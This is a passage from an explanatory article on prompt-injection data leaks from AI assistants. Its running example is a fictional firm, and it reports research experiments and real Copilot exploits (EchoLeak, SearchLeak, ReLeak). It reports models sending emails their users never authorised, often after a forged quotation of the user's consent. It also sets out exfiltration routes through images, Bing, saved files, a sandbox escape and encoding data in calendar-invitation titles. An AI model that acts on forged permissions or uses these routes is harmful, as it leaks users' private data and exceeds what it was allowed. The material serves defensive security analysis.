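| **Code with network access** | Yes, by isolating the program | Only if no listed site passes data on | Fetching data or software while the code runs |
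| **Messages** | Yes, by removing the tool or allowing only drafts | Only if the assistant always writes to the same trusted people | Correspondence with anyone new |

### What makes a message different

Marit's morning summary never needs a picture from a stranger's server, so Halden can remove all such pictures without checking which are harmful. It can't block all email to new suppliers, because some of those messages are necessary.

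The text of an email can also carry any data the assistant has read. A filter that looks for prices could miss them if the assistant wrote the numbers as words or in another language. Restricting the text helps, but even a very limited message carries some information. Suppose Halden's program writes the title of every calendar invitation and leaves the description empty, so the model chooses only one of 16 possible times. Five invitations would then allow

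16⁵ = 1,048,576

combinations, which is enough to encode any six-digit login code. Such a theft would be slow and conspicuous, and nobody could steal a price list this way. But the restriction reduces the leak without closing it.

Halden's network can't easily block the email either. The assistant sends it through Halden's mail service, which delivers it to whatever address the assistant entered. A firewall that blocks suspicious websites detects only an ordinary connection to the mail service.

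Security engineers often reduce risk by giving a program only the tools it needs. This would have stopped the original theft from Halden, because Marit had asked for a summary, and summarising doesn't require an email tool. It wouldn't help if she asked the assistant to answer the morning's mail, because the assistant would need tools to read messages, look up files and send replies, and the attacker needs the same ones. Halden would have to distinguish proper uses of the email tool from improper ones.

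### An approval that may be false

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this distinction depends on facts an attacker can fake. (Abdelnabi was also first author on the paper about Microsoft's email contest.) In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The wording is fine, but the request is legitimate only if the department head really approved the refund, and an assistant can't tell that from the email.

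The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether it's appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. An attacker can make an inappropriate message look appropriate by lying about any of these five things.

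Most defences try to separate instructions from data, but an assistant that ignored every claim in its user's mail would also ignore genuine approvals. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or tricking people. EchoLeak worked in a similar way. Ravia explains that the email got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions seemed to address the human reader and never mentioned AI.

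### The email-assistant experiments

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. In one, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, while in the other, the sender said that an automated reply would be fine or made a similar request. The researchers gave each email to an assistant with a sending tool, along with a request that either allowed replies or asked only for something like a summary.

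Two of Meta's injection classifiers could barely tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the classifiers because they saw only the email, and whether its claim of permission was false depended on what the user had said.

The assistant should never have sent anything when the user had asked only for a summary or something similar. Llama 3.3, an open model, still sent an email 54.0% of the time when the sender falsely claimed permission and 49.8% when the sender didn't, so the claim made little difference. SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist injections, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%.

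Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool with these fixed emails. It sent an unauthorised email in just one of 150 sampled scenarios (0.67%). The researchers then had a second copy of Sonnet write new attack emails and revise them after each failure. This attacker had three separate runs per scenario, with up to 15 attempts in each. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

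The attacker's most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it lower down in the email, as if it belonged to the same conversation. Sonnet had correctly treated the sender's own claim as unproven, but it accepted the same claim when it appeared to come from the user. The best emails also worked on models they weren't written for:

| Model | Success with emails written for Sonnet 4.6 |
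|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 92.6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 89.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 63.3% |

The 96.7% is strong evidence that a persistent attacker could fool these models about permission, but these rates don't measure data theft. An attack counted as a success as soon as the assistant called the email tool, even if the email contained no private data. The attacker could also read the assistant's standing instructions, which real attackers usually can't. Those instructions told the assistant to send appropriate emails directly, without drafting them or asking the user. Had it asked, the user would have had a chance to stop each email.

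Halden could also check for the most common trick, an email that quotes something Marit supposedly wrote. A program can look for the original in her sent mail. The assistant in the experiment couldn't do this because its only tool was for sending.

In a second kind of attack, the attacker was supposed to rely only on arguments, such as the harm that a delay might cause, without inventing the user's permission. This rarely worked on Sonnet but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure cautiously because the attacker kept breaking the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

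### Mistakes without an attacker

Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier examples, three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests. After the models had seen up to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Past correspondence therefore helps an assistant judge what its user wants, but a patient attacker can manipulate that correspondence.

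The other experiment is closer to a mail leak. A colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked for both an internal job the user had authorised, like creating a ticket, and a message to the outsider that the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. None of these scenarios included forged permission to override that instruction.

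### What the theorem proves

The paper also contains a short proof. Suppose Brevik Valves, one of Halden's suppliers, writes that Marit agreed by phone to share a drawing, and asks the assistant to send it. The claim may be true, or a criminal may have broken into Brevik's mailbox and written the same email. The assistant has the same information in both cases, so it must send the drawing with the same probability, *p*.

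It then gives the drawing to the criminal with probability *p*, and fails the real supplier with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of them must be 50% or more. A better model can't escape this, because the information it would need isn't there.

The proof is correct, but it covers only cases that the assistant can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state in their appendix that such cases may not exist in every deployment, and that checking can remove them. If the assistant asked Marit about the phone call, for example, the two cases would no longer look the same. In the abstract, they go further and suggest that an attacker can "always" construct a convincing context. Their informal argument is that attackers can invent endless stories and each check covers only some of them. The claim is plausible, but the theorem doesn't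 prove it or show how often such cases arise.

One of the two errors may also be worse than the other. If Halden thought that leaking a drawing was 200 times as bad as failing to answer a supplier, the assistant should send the drawing only when fewer than one in 201 such emails came from a criminal. Provenance rules are the cautious option because they don't allow the assistant to treat the email's claim as permission, even when the claim is true.

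The theorem applies to any action, including loading an image, but it matters most for messages. Marit has almost no legitimate reason to load an image whose web address contains Halden's prices, so Halden can set *p* to zero for such images and lose almost nothing. But setting *p* to zero for messages to suppliers would stop a large part of her work.

### Microsoft keeps having to close the image route

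Microsoft has repeatedly had to fix leaks through images in Microsoft 365 Copilot since 2025, which suggests that images may not be so easy to give up.

Ravia's team reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June, after the fix. Copilot could reach only the organisation's own resources, so it had no simple way to contact an outsider, and the team used links and images instead. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed those written in an alternative syntax. Microsoft also restricted the user's browser to loading images on Copilot's page from about 30 domains. One belonged to Teams and hosted a service that would fetch any web address on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker.

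The same list included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described how an attacker could use Bing in much the same way. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot treated part of the link as an instruction. It searched the victim's mail and put the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's filter turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser had already requested the image from Bing, whose server then contacted the attacker.

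The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a CVE number on June 4, 2026, and Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another leak through a malicious link, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also patched. Then Simonovich disclosed ReLeak in December, with three more routes:

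| Attack | What carried the data | What passed it to the attacker | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EchoLeak** | An image in Copilot's answer | A Teams service | By June 2025 |
| **SearchLeak** | An image in Copilot's answer | Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| **ReLeak, code** | A program that Copilot ran | Nothing, it went directly | September 17, 2026 |
| **ReLeak, files** | A link in a document that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background processing of files | November 11, 2026 |
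| **ReLeak, images** | An image in Copilot's answer | Bing | November 15, 2026 |

Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the image route resembled SearchLeak's but needed no click. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak evidently still let Bing pass data on in some cases. The researchers reported all three routes between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took about three months or longer to close the image route.

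In the file route, Copilot saved a document in the user's OneDrive or SharePoint, and Microsoft's servers followed the link inside it, though nobody had opened the file. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the data reached the researchers' server between one and eight minutes after the chat ended. The code route broke out of a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic. Agents built in Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

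This history is good evidence against relying on a list of approved destinations. Such a list works only if no site on it will fetch pages from elsewhere, and large companies run many services designed to do that. New features also add routes. Copilot could leak data through a saved document only after it gained the ability to save documents. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

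These leaks are weaker evidence that images are harder to close than messages. Microsoft could fix each one without removing anything users wanted, and a company that accepts Lockdown Mode's losses can block the whole category. The number of published attacks isn't a fair measure either, because Ravia's team used images when Copilot offered no easier way to get data out. An attacker whose target can send email doesn't need to go through Bing.

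### Messages are easier to check

Messaging does give the defender one advantage, because an email leaves in a single tool call that names its recipient. A program can read the whole message before it is sent, compare the address with a list, and record what it did. When data leaks through images and files, the program has much less to check. In SearchLeak, the request left while Copilot was still writing its answer, and the browser contacted an address that belonged to Microsoft. In ReLeak's file route, the data left after the conversation had ended.

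Halden could also have its mail server hold every email from an assistant to a new address for an hour. If an attacker wrote to 100 employees and fooled several of their assistants, the server would be holding several price lists addressed to the same unknown company, and could stop them all, including the first. An image can't be held for an hour, because the user expects to see the answer immediately. Most suppliers can wait that long for an email, though a buyer trying to secure the last valves in stock might not want the delay.

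A delay helps only if a person or program examines the message in the meantime. A single email from one assistant wouldn't look unusual, and the address wouldn't stand out if the attacker were a regular supplier. After a theft by email, Halden could still use the log to find out which prices the supplier had received and renegotiate with that in mind, whereas it might never learn that the same prices had left through Bing.
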